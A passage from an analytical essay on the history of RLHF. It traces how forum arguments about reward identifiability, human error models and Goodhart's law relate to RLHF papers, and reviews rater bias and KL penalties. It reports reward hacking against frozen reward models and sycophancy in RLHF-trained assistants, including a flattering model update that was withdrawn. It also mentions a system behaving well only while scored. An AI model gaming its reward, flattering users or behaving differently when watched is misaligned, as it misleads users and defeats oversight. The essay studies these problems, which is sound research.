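Leike and colleagues cite this result only against inverse reinforcement learning, a rival to their own plan. They note that a reward of zero everywhere always fits the data. If the person is fully rational and the machine can choose what tasks to set her, the reward becomes identifiable, and researchers can relax some of the assumptions about her rationality. But in full generality, they write, the problem "becomes impossible to solve". They also object, on practical grounds, that asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it oneself for several days to convey the preference.

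They don't ask whether the impossibility also affects reward modelling, though by their own definitions it must affect at least part of it. In the same passage they describe inverse reinforcement learning as the kind of reward modelling whose feedback is a person's behaviour. Elsewhere they propose to start with established forms of feedback, and give preference labels and demonstrations as examples. Demonstrations are behaviour, so the argument they cite against a rival approach also applies to one of their own sources of data.

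Armstrong and Mindermann thank Leike, his co-author Shane Legg and Paul Christiano in their acknowledgements, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely reason for the omission.

Leike and colleagues rely instead on their Assumption 1: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They reason that most people learn what others intend without much trouble, and that machine learning has done well with fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. They conclude that a system with enough capacity and the right training should be able to learn a user's intentions from data.

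Armstrong and Mindermann start from the same fact, that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. The impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, so people must share some beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that they go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. On this view, human success at reading intentions shows that a learner that already has the right assumptions can do the task, but gives little information about a learner that has only the data.

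The comparison with cats and dogs is weaker than it looks for the same reason. The label "cat" on a photograph is usually correct, so a network that learns to predict such labels very well does what its designers wanted. Learning to predict which clip a person will pick does not give the designers what they wanted, however accurate the predictions, because the correct answer is whatever the person wanted, and nobody has written that down.

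The two papers come closest to contradicting each other on whether unlimited data is enough to learn the reward. Leike and colleagues write that with infinite data from the right distribution and a large enough model, "we can learn the correct reward function", if necessary by storing every answer in a table. This is true if each answer reports the reward or depends on it in a known way. If the answers are choices made by an unknown planner, the infinite table contains the policy but does not determine the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes an observer who already knows the full policy.

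Leike and colleagues say that alignment may need more than a large quantity of labelled data, and that models may need the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others. A normative assumption could be such a bias. But they are mainly concerned with how a reward model will handle situations it wasn't trained on, and they don't connect inductive bias to whether the training answers have a unique interpretation.

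They also argue that a correct reward function must exist. If some behaviour avoids all the problems on their list, then a function that rewards exactly that behaviour would be correct. They add that a reward model might not be able to represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. But the impossibility result concerns whether observation can identify a correct reward function, so it is compatible with any number of them existing.

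"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) states as an assumption, Assumption 1, that user intentions can be learned to sufficient accuracy, and it acknowledges that success isn't guaranteed. The assumption requires only enough accuracy to serve one user, which is a lower standard than recovering everything a person values.

### What comparisons can identify

A rater who compares clips also has a policy, a rule that turns each question into an answer, so the impossibility result applies to her answers as much as to what the tea drinker does each morning. Unless the designers assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants, the answers are compatible with any reward function.

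RLHF avoids this by assuming a planner, namely the comparison formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. It is the two-option case of what researchers call noisy rationality, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe noisy rationality as one specific planning algorithm among many. With the planner fixed, only one unknown remains, and rearranging the formula gives it directly:

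r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that the rater prefers clip 1, and r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. If the tea drinker now varies a little and chooses tea on 90 mornings out of 100, the formula gives tea a higher reward than coffee by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. More observations give a more exact estimate of P and of this difference. If she also compares coffee with water, the formula gives the difference between tea and water as well. In this sense the rewards are identifiable, apart from their overall level.

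The inferred difference in reward changes if we assume a different planner, even with the same hundred mornings. With the 10% allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made, a 90% preference implies that she picks tea about 94% of the time when she isn't answering at random, and the difference rises to about 2.8. If the planner favours the worse option, the difference is −2.2, and if it ignores rewards, the difference can't be inferred from her choices.

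Comparison data can test part of the assumption, which may seem surprising after a proof that behaviour is compatible with anything. Suppose tea beats coffee 73% of the time and coffee beats water 73% of the time. Under the formula, the scores in each pair then differ by about 1, so tea should score about 2 more than water and beat it about 88% of the time. If tea beats water only 60% of the time, no set of scores will fit. This planner is then mistaken, because either the formula is wrong or the value of a drink depends on what it is compared with.

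But they can't show that it is right. Reversing both the planner and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, including the 88%. The usual check on a reward model, how often it predicts comparisons held back from training, has the same limitation. Even a perfect score shows only that the planner and the reward together reproduce the rater's answers, not that the reward is what she wants.

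People designing experiments assume, by common sense, that raters don't pick the clips they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and it is a very safe one. A more realistic danger is a rater who usually picks what she wants but has a consistent bias on certain questions, perhaps favouring whatever sounds confident. The formula treats random mistakes as noise but counts a consistent bias as part of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that repeated mistakes distort inferences that assume noisy rationality.

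The early experiments are less reassuring on this point than their results suggest. Many of the runs in 2017 and 2018 used a simulated rater, whose answers came directly from the quantity the reward model was supposed to recover, with no human planner in between. Those runs could show whether the training worked, but not whether the formula describes people. Even in this easier setting, a reward can be identifiable in principle but difficult to learn from limited data. In a plot that Leike and colleagues reproduce from Ibarz and colleagues, who relied mostly on a simulated rater, the learned reward followed the true score well in Atari games such as Beamrider and Hero but poorly in Breakout and Private Eye.

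The runs with human raters are better evidence. When a robot trained on people's comparisons scores well on a hidden reward function, the formula must have been close enough for that task. But the raters were told what to look for, and they could see most of what mattered in a clip lasting a second or two.

### How much has to be assumed

An obvious reply to Armstrong is to ask the woman what she wants. If she says she'd have preferred coffee but can't be bothered to wait for it, we learn something that her choice of tea doesn't show. Armstrong proposed trusting people when they say they regret something, and later, in a follow-up post, *Normative assumptions*, he considered using their statements to decide between planners.

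He noted that people lie and are biased about themselves, so some of their statements will be wrong. He added that a machine could learn to discount the wrong ones from a database of labelled lies, but people would have to supply the labels, which amounts to asking them again. He then imagined a procedure that applies machine learning to a great many statements about values, and to statements about those statements. He thought it "not completely useless" as a definition of human values, but expected it to fail hideously in some extreme cases.

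That procedure is not far from RLHF. A rater who says which clip is better is making a judgment about value, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to infer values from actions such as picking up a cup of tea. The reply is therefore stronger for RLHF, but the designers still have to assume that the rater's judgment is accurate, or accurate apart from random slips. Armstrong accepted that no method avoids this kind of assumption. He wrote that all training data are human answers of some sort, though he thought some ways of using them were better than others. He suggested teaching a machine to recognise the emotions and life stories that people care about before letting it interpret their answers.

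Armstrong used variations on the anchoring bias to show what kind of knowledge the machine would need. People who have just heard a high but irrelevant number tend to offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Armstrong was willing to bet that they would also offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. In a final version, the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. In each case, something other than the product changes the price in a similar way. But he would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult rational, with the private insult in between. People's idea of what ought to matter changes from case to case, and the prices don't show that change.

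Others thought that a few modest assumptions would be enough to infer values from behaviour. In the comments under the reprint of Armstrong's essay, one reader said he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and thought this was reason enough to reject an anti-rational planner. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But very many wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and he argued that excluding them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader answered that a single test excludes large numbers of bad candidates at once. Armstrong strongly disagreed that such simple constraints would be enough, and wanted to see them written out. The reader then sketched a scoring rule that would reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity, more heavily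 in the reward function than in the planner.

Another reply in the same thread divided the difficulty into two questions, whether the assumptions are correct and whether there are enough of them to reach the right answer. RLHF does well on the second, because a single formula reduces the compatible rewards to one, apart from the overall level. Armstrong was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that narrowing them down must take a huge number of assumptions. Whether the formula is correct remains open, and for any particular group of raters it's largely an empirical question about how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann were also more hopeful than the title of the original essay suggests. They considered noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and saw a large space to explore between them. They praised an attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner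 and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes.

A more practical reply is that nobody needs a unique answer. The reader with the knife argued that people aren't literally made of a planner and a reward, so no way of dividing them is true, though some are more useful than others. This fits the backflip well, because any number of reward functions would have taught the robot to flip, and it makes no difference which of them the reward model learned. The reply works as long as the system stays in situations where the candidate reward functions give the same ranking. Two reward functions can rank every clip the raters saw in the same order and still rank a new clip differently, and a policy in training keeps producing new behaviour. New comparisons can resolve some of these differences, but the system still interprets the raters' answers using the same assumed planner.

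Identifying a reward from comparisons also presupposes that there is a reward to identify. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, challenging the ideas that human behaviour roughly maximises expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent people's preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. Its alternatives allow for limited reasoning, values with no common scale, and preferences that people construct rather than look up. If a rater makes up her mind only when asked, or values two outputs in ways she can't trade off against each other, the difference r₁ − r₂ may not correspond to anything she had beforehand. The formula will still calculate a difference from her answers, and collecting more answers would make that number more precise but wouldn't turn it into a measure of her values.

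## The argument that human mistakes must be modelled

RLHF infers what people want from their choices by assuming how the two are related. Christiano warned about such assumptions in 2015, in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", two years before his own RLHF paper. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The easy goal inference problem is to use that table to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this simplified problem was far from solved.

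Armstrong's impossibility result starts from the same complete knowledge of behaviour, but Christiano was asking what a machine needs to do better than the person it learns from. A program that predicts a chess player's moves perfectly will play exactly as well as she does, blunders included. To improve on her, it has to know which moves were blunders. This is easy to find out in chess because the rules define winning. No comparable rules exist for designing a city or running a company, two of Christiano's examples, so the machine would need a model of how people's choices depart from their goals. He called this error model "the main affair".

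Christiano doubted that the usual machine learning approach could produce a model of human mistakes. Researchers normally keep whichever model predicts better, but predicting a person's behaviour better doesn't show which parts of it to discard as mistakes. The error models in use at the time were very simple. Some added noise to the observations, and others treated people as choosing at random, with better actions more likely. Christiano expected a realistic model of human imperfection to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. He acknowledged that simple error models had been good enough so far in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another.

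### When the model of the person is wrong

A designer could write down the best available model of human mistakes and improve it as failures appear. In his note to Steinhardt's essay, Shah expected such a model to be incomplete and inaccurate but still better than assuming that people choose optimally. Steinhardt explained why an inaccurate model can do more damage than one might expect. A model is mis-specified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. For example, if someone fits a straight line to points on a curve, the slope depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from. More points from the same stretch make the estimated slope more precise, but the line still fits poorly elsewhere.

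Values are a harder case than curves because nobody can observe them directly. Steinhardt's example was a model that infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy. If people want cold drinks on hot days and the model has no temperature data, it may attribute the preference to something else that coincides with hot weather, or treat buyers as more random than they are. It could still forecast sales well in either case.

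Evans and Steinhardt worked through an example in which Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing it gives her a reward R, which an algorithm has to infer from what she does each day. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the ninth day.

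They compared two algorithms on this problem, using the same data. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its final estimate of R was only slightly higher than its initial one. For most of the nine days, more data made its estimate less accurate. The second algorithm allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

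Evans and Steinhardt also described someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal but has a few details wrong could easily be less accurate. This raises a concern for RLHF, because reward models are also usually tested on how well they predict people's answers.

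A commenter on Steinhardt's essay replied that a sufficiently capable system would not keep using a straight line but would try other models until one fitted. This works for the curve, because a better curve makes better predictions, but it is less convincing for values, since on Armstrong's argument very different accounts of what a person wants can predict her behaviour equally well. Steinhardt himself suggested requiring good predictions across many hypothetical situations, though he admitted it was unclear how to train for this when nobody observes the hypotheticals.

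### Learning the mistakes from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine could learn a model of human error, so that nobody would have to write one down. It used twelve simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares on each grid carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people covered five biased types and an optimal one, each with and without random noise. The biased types gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or over- or underestimated the risk of slipping into a bad square. A neural network had to learn how each simulated person planned and then use that to infer the rewards.

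The impossibility result rules this out without a further assumption, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, the network was trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, it had no known rewards but started as a copy of an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are at least close to rational. The researchers then planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured the share of the maximum true reward that the route collected.

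| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn the biases with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with extra assumptions. The drop from 86% to 3% shows how much the result depended on the assumption that people are roughly rational, which was not learned from the data.

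The neural network was also only an approximate planner, which reduced its performance. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98%, compared with 87% for the version with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner was ahead for all six demonstrators without random noise, but it did so badly on some of the noisy ones that its average over all twelve was 72%. The experiments did not involve real people, which Shah and colleagues describe as the main limitation.

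The paper engages with the forum argument more fully than any of the sampled papers. It cites Christiano's essay and both essays on mis-specification at their original blog addresses, along with Armstrong and Mindermann, and it builds its experiment around the problem they describe. It appeared at a refereed conference, which shows that peer review did not always keep blog posts out of reference lists. But Shah had edited the 2018 series, and the paper infers rewards from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

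Other academic work on inferring rewards also addressed the subject. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) cites both Shah's paper and the essay by Evans and Steinhardt. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* starts from the point that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any standard model, including noisy rationality. Anca Dragan, one of Shah's co-authors, gave a talk called *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) after taking an AI safety job at Google DeepMind.

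### Random and systematic error

The error model in the 2017 paper is one of the simple kinds that Christiano had described two years earlier. It assumes that people tend to choose the better clip and that 10% of their answers are random. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues note that their formula treats a rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that one could instead infer how much she discounts the future. The footnote comes close to the problem with Alice, though discounting matters little in a clip of one or two seconds. The paper doesn't cite the 2015 essay.

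To see what this error model can and can't handle, suppose that answer A is better than answer B by 1 point. The comparison formula says that a rater picks A 73% of the time, and 10% random answers bring this down to 71%. Now suppose that B has a more confident tone and that raters overvalue the tone by 2 points. They choose as if B were better by 1, so the formula gives A only 27%, or 29% with the random answers included. If the raters answer independently, the two cases look like this:

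| | Random errors only | Random errors and a bias towards confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| One rater picks A | 71% | 29% |
| A majority of 9 raters picks A | 91% | 9% |
| A majority of 101 raters picks A | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| Two raters agree with each other | 59% | 59% |

Collecting more answers averages out the random errors. Even a designer who forgot to allow for them would estimate A's lead at 0.89 instead of 1, which still puts A first. With the bias, a designer who allows for exactly the right number of random answers will estimate from 100 comparisons that B leads by 1, give or take about 0.26. After 10,000 comparisons the margin of error shrinks to about 0.03, but the estimate still wrongly puts B first.

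A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn that a confident tone is worth 2 points, and it would predict the raters' judgments very well. Those judgments don't show that the 2 points are a mistake, and someone who thinks confidence makes an answer better would call them a preference.

The 2017 experiments were very unlikely to run into this problem. The original reward functions for the robot tasks penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because raters can't see torque in a video. That was reasonable, but it also removed from the test a case where people's judgments would have differed from the true reward in a consistent direction. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones.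 Christiano and colleagues suggest that raters made errors, that contractors were inconsistent with each other, or that they worked at an uneven pace, and hope that better ways of collecting answers might help with some of this.

### Judgments instead of behaviour

RLHF avoids part of the problem by asking people for judgments. Alice's procrastination misleads an algorithm that watches her, but if asked, she would say she'd rather have the paper finished. In another example from Evans and Steinhardt, someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, and an algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk. Asking her would correct that mistake too. Weak will, clumsiness and forgotten passwords all distort what people do much more than what they say they prefer.

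Learning from raters' judgements also answers Christiano's worry that a perfect model of a person can do no more than imitate, since raters only have to recognise good work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters preferred the summaries of both models trained on human feedback to those that Reddit users had written of their own posts, although the training included no model of why people write poor summaries.

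But even if the reply is right, learning is still limited by what people can recognise, rather than by what they can do. Christiano's essay had already partly allowed for the reply, since his machine observes what the user says as well as what she does, and can ask clarifying questions. The remaining mistakes are errors of judgment, such as overvaluing a confident tone, and learning from comparisons carries them directly into the reward.

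### What the language papers found about their raters

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues thought they had found a mistake of this kind. Their main summarising model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, and they liked a program that copies the first three sentences of the source even better.

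Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The first was that the instructions told raters to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. The second explanation was that copying is very easy to check, so raters who mainly looked for it could work quickly. The researchers wrote that there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated, and that they had failed to detect it in time.

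The paper's figures on agreement allow a rough test of whether the raters' errors were random. Two of the authors answered 100 of the raters' questions, each time picking the best of four texts. If the raters differed from the authors only in sometimes answering at random, the rate of agreement between authors and raters should fall between the rate among authors and the rate among raters. The fourth row below gives that expected rate, calculated from the paper's numbers.

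| Agreement on the best of four | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 25% | 25% |
| Between authors | 62% | 61% |
| Between raters | 38% | 46% |
| Between an author and a rater, if the raters' errors were random | 47% | 52% |
| Between an author and a rater, as measured | 44% | 38% |

For cheerful continuations, random error explains the numbers well. For summaries it doesn't, because the raters agreed with each other more than they agreed with the authors. They seem to have shared an idea of a good summary that the authors didn't have. With 100 questions the measured rates are uncertain by about 5 points, so this is decent evidence but not conclusive. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, but in its appendix those are the figures for raters with each other.)

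Ziegler and colleagues came close to the forum's argument in their discussion, without citing it. They put the word "noise" in quotation marks and warned that collecting more answers and averaging them would not resolve all the difficulties. They proposed asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best one. But they named data quality as the limiting factor and treated the problem as something to fix through better questions and closer supervision.

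"Learning to summarize from human feedback" took up the second of these. OpenAI sent raters large batches of comparisons instead of a continuous stream, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Raters were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the rates aren't comparable with the ones from 2019, but they suggest that the raters no longer had a shared bias of their own.

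The 2020 paper defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers', so it could treat error as a matter of rater quality. Under this definition, a rater is wrong when she disagrees with the researchers, and training can correct her. Any bias she shares with the researchers becomes part of the definition of a good summary.

When the researchers looked again at copying, their raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. On Reddit posts, however, copying did badly with the newly trained raters. The earlier raters may therefore have been right about the news articles, where the human-written summaries were poor, and wrong about the Reddit posts. They had preferred the copied sentences for 89% of the news articles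 and 97% of the Reddit posts, so the researchers had to make a separate judgment to tell the two cases apart.

The trained models also wrote longer summaries, and raters might have preferred them simply for their length. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the larger model's summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. The paper doesn't call a preference for longer summaries a mistake, since the right length depends on how much detail someone wants. It corrected the evaluation for length but not the reward model. The correction is a small, hand-made model of one possible bias, but the paper doesn't make the general argument that shared mistakes must be modelled.

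*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, moved from summaries to a much broader range of requests, some on sensitive subjects. OpenAI chose raters with a screening test and again gave them detailed instructions and a chat room. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired to test whether the model also suited people who had not helped train it, did so 77.3% of the time. The paper calls these rates quite high for such a complex task and compares them with the 73% among researchers in 2020.

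High agreement suggests that raters are careful, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased. In the confident-tone example, two raters agree 59% of the time whether both have the bias or neither does. Comparing raters with researchers is more informative, because an unbiased researcher would agree with a biased rater only 41% of the time. But a second group of raters who also favoured confident answers would approve of the model for the same bad reason as the first.

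Later work has kept this view of the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has a section on the importance of agreement between researchers and labellers, which discusses the mismatch that Ziegler and colleagues found. It adds that people's preferences can also be inconsistent across types of feedback, which suggests that careful raters alone aren't enough to establish what people want.

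### Answers that please the rater

The best-known systematic error in RLHF is sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's stated view. Models without RLHF training did this too, so raters can't be the only cause. But RLHF didn't remove the tendency, which it might have done if raters reliably preferred honest answers.

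In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and then examined the kind of comparison data used to train such systems. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. This closely resembles the example with the confident tone, except that here the raters rewarded agreement.

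In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Millions of users supplied those ratings, so the problem was not a shortage of data.

Selecting raters carefully might reduce sycophancy, since a hired rater has less reason than a user to enjoy the flattery. But the preference for flattery seems widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. The sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and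 were more willing to use those models again.

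## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

A reward model would make errors even if its raters never did, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else. Reinforcement learning then searches for outputs with a high predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions are wrong. Forum writers had argued for years that a strong optimiser would turn small errors in its objective into enormous losses. This argument is easier to test than the ones about identifying values or modelling mistakes, and four of the sampled papers tested at least part of it.

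### Fragile values and Goodhart's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the strongest version of the claim in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals came reliably, and in detail, from human morality. His main example is a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. Similarly, a mind that lacked only the idea that feelings should be about something real would feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends when it was doing neither.

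Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission could be fatal, but not that every omission would be. He presented the essay as a conclusion and left out most of the argument, which he said ran through three-quarters of his earlier posts. The claim depends a good deal on the optimiser's strength. Yudkowsky had in mind a maximiser that controls the future and spends most of it on the best option found so far, whereas a person who didn't mind repetition could still lead a fairly ordinary life.

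The statistical side of the argument is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In a LessWrong post of December 2017, Scott Garrabrant argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms and illustrated them with examples about height and basketball.

| Kind | What goes wrong | In basketball | In a reward model |
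|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest measured value also selects for lucky errors | The tallest person in a crowd is probably not its best player | The top-scoring answer probably owes part of its score to the model's errors |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy pads its answers |
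| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at extreme values | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Longer answers were better in the training data, but beyond some length they aren't |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | Hopeful players lie about their height | A capable system behaves well only while people are scoring it |

The two examples about answer length come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the most thorough study of over-optimisation in the sample.

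Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) turned the post into a short paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, with simple models of the mechanisms. They split the extremal kind in two. In the first, the world itself works differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge becomes unreliable above the speeds it was designed for. In the second, the relationship fitted to the data is too simple. It works well enough in the observed range, but selecting for high values moves the system to where the neglected terms matter. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons seems an obvious candidate for this second problem.

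The four kinds of Goodhart effect do very different amounts of damage. In the regressional model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point on the measure brings half a point of the goal on average. The highest-scoring option is then still the best choice, and pushing the measure higher doesn't make the expected result worse. True quality can fall only if the noise has a different distribution or another effect is present. The forums had no single position on how bad the problem was. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that regressional effects can't be avoided with any inexact measure, while the forum post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treated both regressional and extremal effects as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid.

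### Which version the papers credit

The machine learning paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking, eighteen months before Garrabrant's post. A designer chooses an objective that seems to correlate closely with the task, but the correlation breaks when a system optimises the objective strongly. The paper credited the idea to economics. It also warned that a learned reward function with many inputs may be open to hacking if it takes absurdly high values along even one dimension, which fairly describes the extremal kind of Goodhart's law.

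Two early RLHF papers, Christiano et al. (2017) and Ibarz et al. (2018), credit the version of this argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law was also available by the time of the second paper. Citing "Concrete Problems" isn't surprising, since Dario Amodei co-wrote all three papers and Christiano co-wrote two.

By 2022 the credit had shifted to forum writing. Gao and colleagues spend a section asking whether each of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart's Law could explain their results. They also cite Krakovna and Kumar's *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), which fits the same four kinds into another classification of safety problems. The citation gives the address of Krakovna's personal blog, where the post was cross-posted from the Alignment Forum. A third reference, to a 2022 post by Ajeya Cotra,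 gives a forum address. The reference list omits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", even though John Schulman co-wrote both that paper and the one by Gao and colleagues.

Garrabrant's argument therefore gets the grade "engaged with" for this paper, which it reached mainly through its academic version. Armstrong's impossibility result reached Leike and colleagues in a similar way, but Gao and colleagues applied Garrabrant's argument to their own method.

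### Fixed reward models in games

Christiano and colleagues ran into the problem when they removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. In one variation, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning. As the policy improved, its behaviour moved away from the clips the reward model had seen, and the model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score, so the same volley could repeat forever.

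These runs used the simulated rater, so human error did not cause the result. The result resembles, on a small scale, Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. In both, the objective omits something the designers wanted, and the agent repeats one sequence indefinitely. Nothing was at stake in these runs, and the remedy was to keep asking for comparisons during training. The paper concluded that human feedback needs to be given throughout reinforcement learning, not just once at the start.

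A year later Ibarz and colleagues tested the same weakness on purpose. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each Atari game, froze it, and trained a new player from scratch against it. Starting with a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier, but it didn't significantly help in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new players did much worse than players trained alongside a changing reward model. Their predicted reward rose while their game score fell sharply, because they had found loopholes in the frozen model. The paper plots only one run for each of these three games, which is enough to show that scores fell but not to draw conclusions from the exact shape of the decline.

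When a rater keeps answering questions during training, the rater's answers tend to close loopholes in the learned reward. Once the agent starts using a loophole often, clips of it reach the rater, who marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. Even with fresh comparisons, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the answers were wrong. They judged that keeping a person in the training loop effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari games. The limitation to Atari matters because the remedy works only if the rater can recognise the exploit as bad behaviour.

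### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues added a second safeguard for language models by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. That starting point is a model trained on ordinary text, which already writes sensible sentences, and the reward model learns from samples of roughly that kind. If training takes the policy far from there, the reward model has to score text unlike anything it was trained on.

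They measured the movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short. Call the original model ρ and the model in training π. Then

KL(π, ρ) = average of ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) over the outputs y that π produces

If the new model produced only the most cheerful tenth of the old one's outputs, in their old proportions, each of them would be ten times as likely as before. The divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3. (Researchers call the units nats.) An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. During training, the reward for each output becomes

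reward = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

where r(y) is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an output that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points, so making it more common is worthwhile only if its score is good enough to cover the charge. Ziegler and colleagues either fixed β or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

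In the forum taxonomy, the penalty is a defence against extremal effects. Garrabrant had suggested much the same remedy, picking options that score highly but not so highly that they fall far outside the range of familiar cases. But machine learning researchers routinely penalise extreme solutions, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the idea came from his post.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* varied the strength of the penalty to test how far a reward model can be optimised before it stops being useful. OpenAI trained several summarising models this way, and raters compared their output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the models with the highest predicted rewards wrote worse summaries. The frozen Atari models had shown the same pattern, but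 here people judged the results. This test is expensive because each level of optimisation needs a new batch of human comparisons.

### A reward model in place of the human

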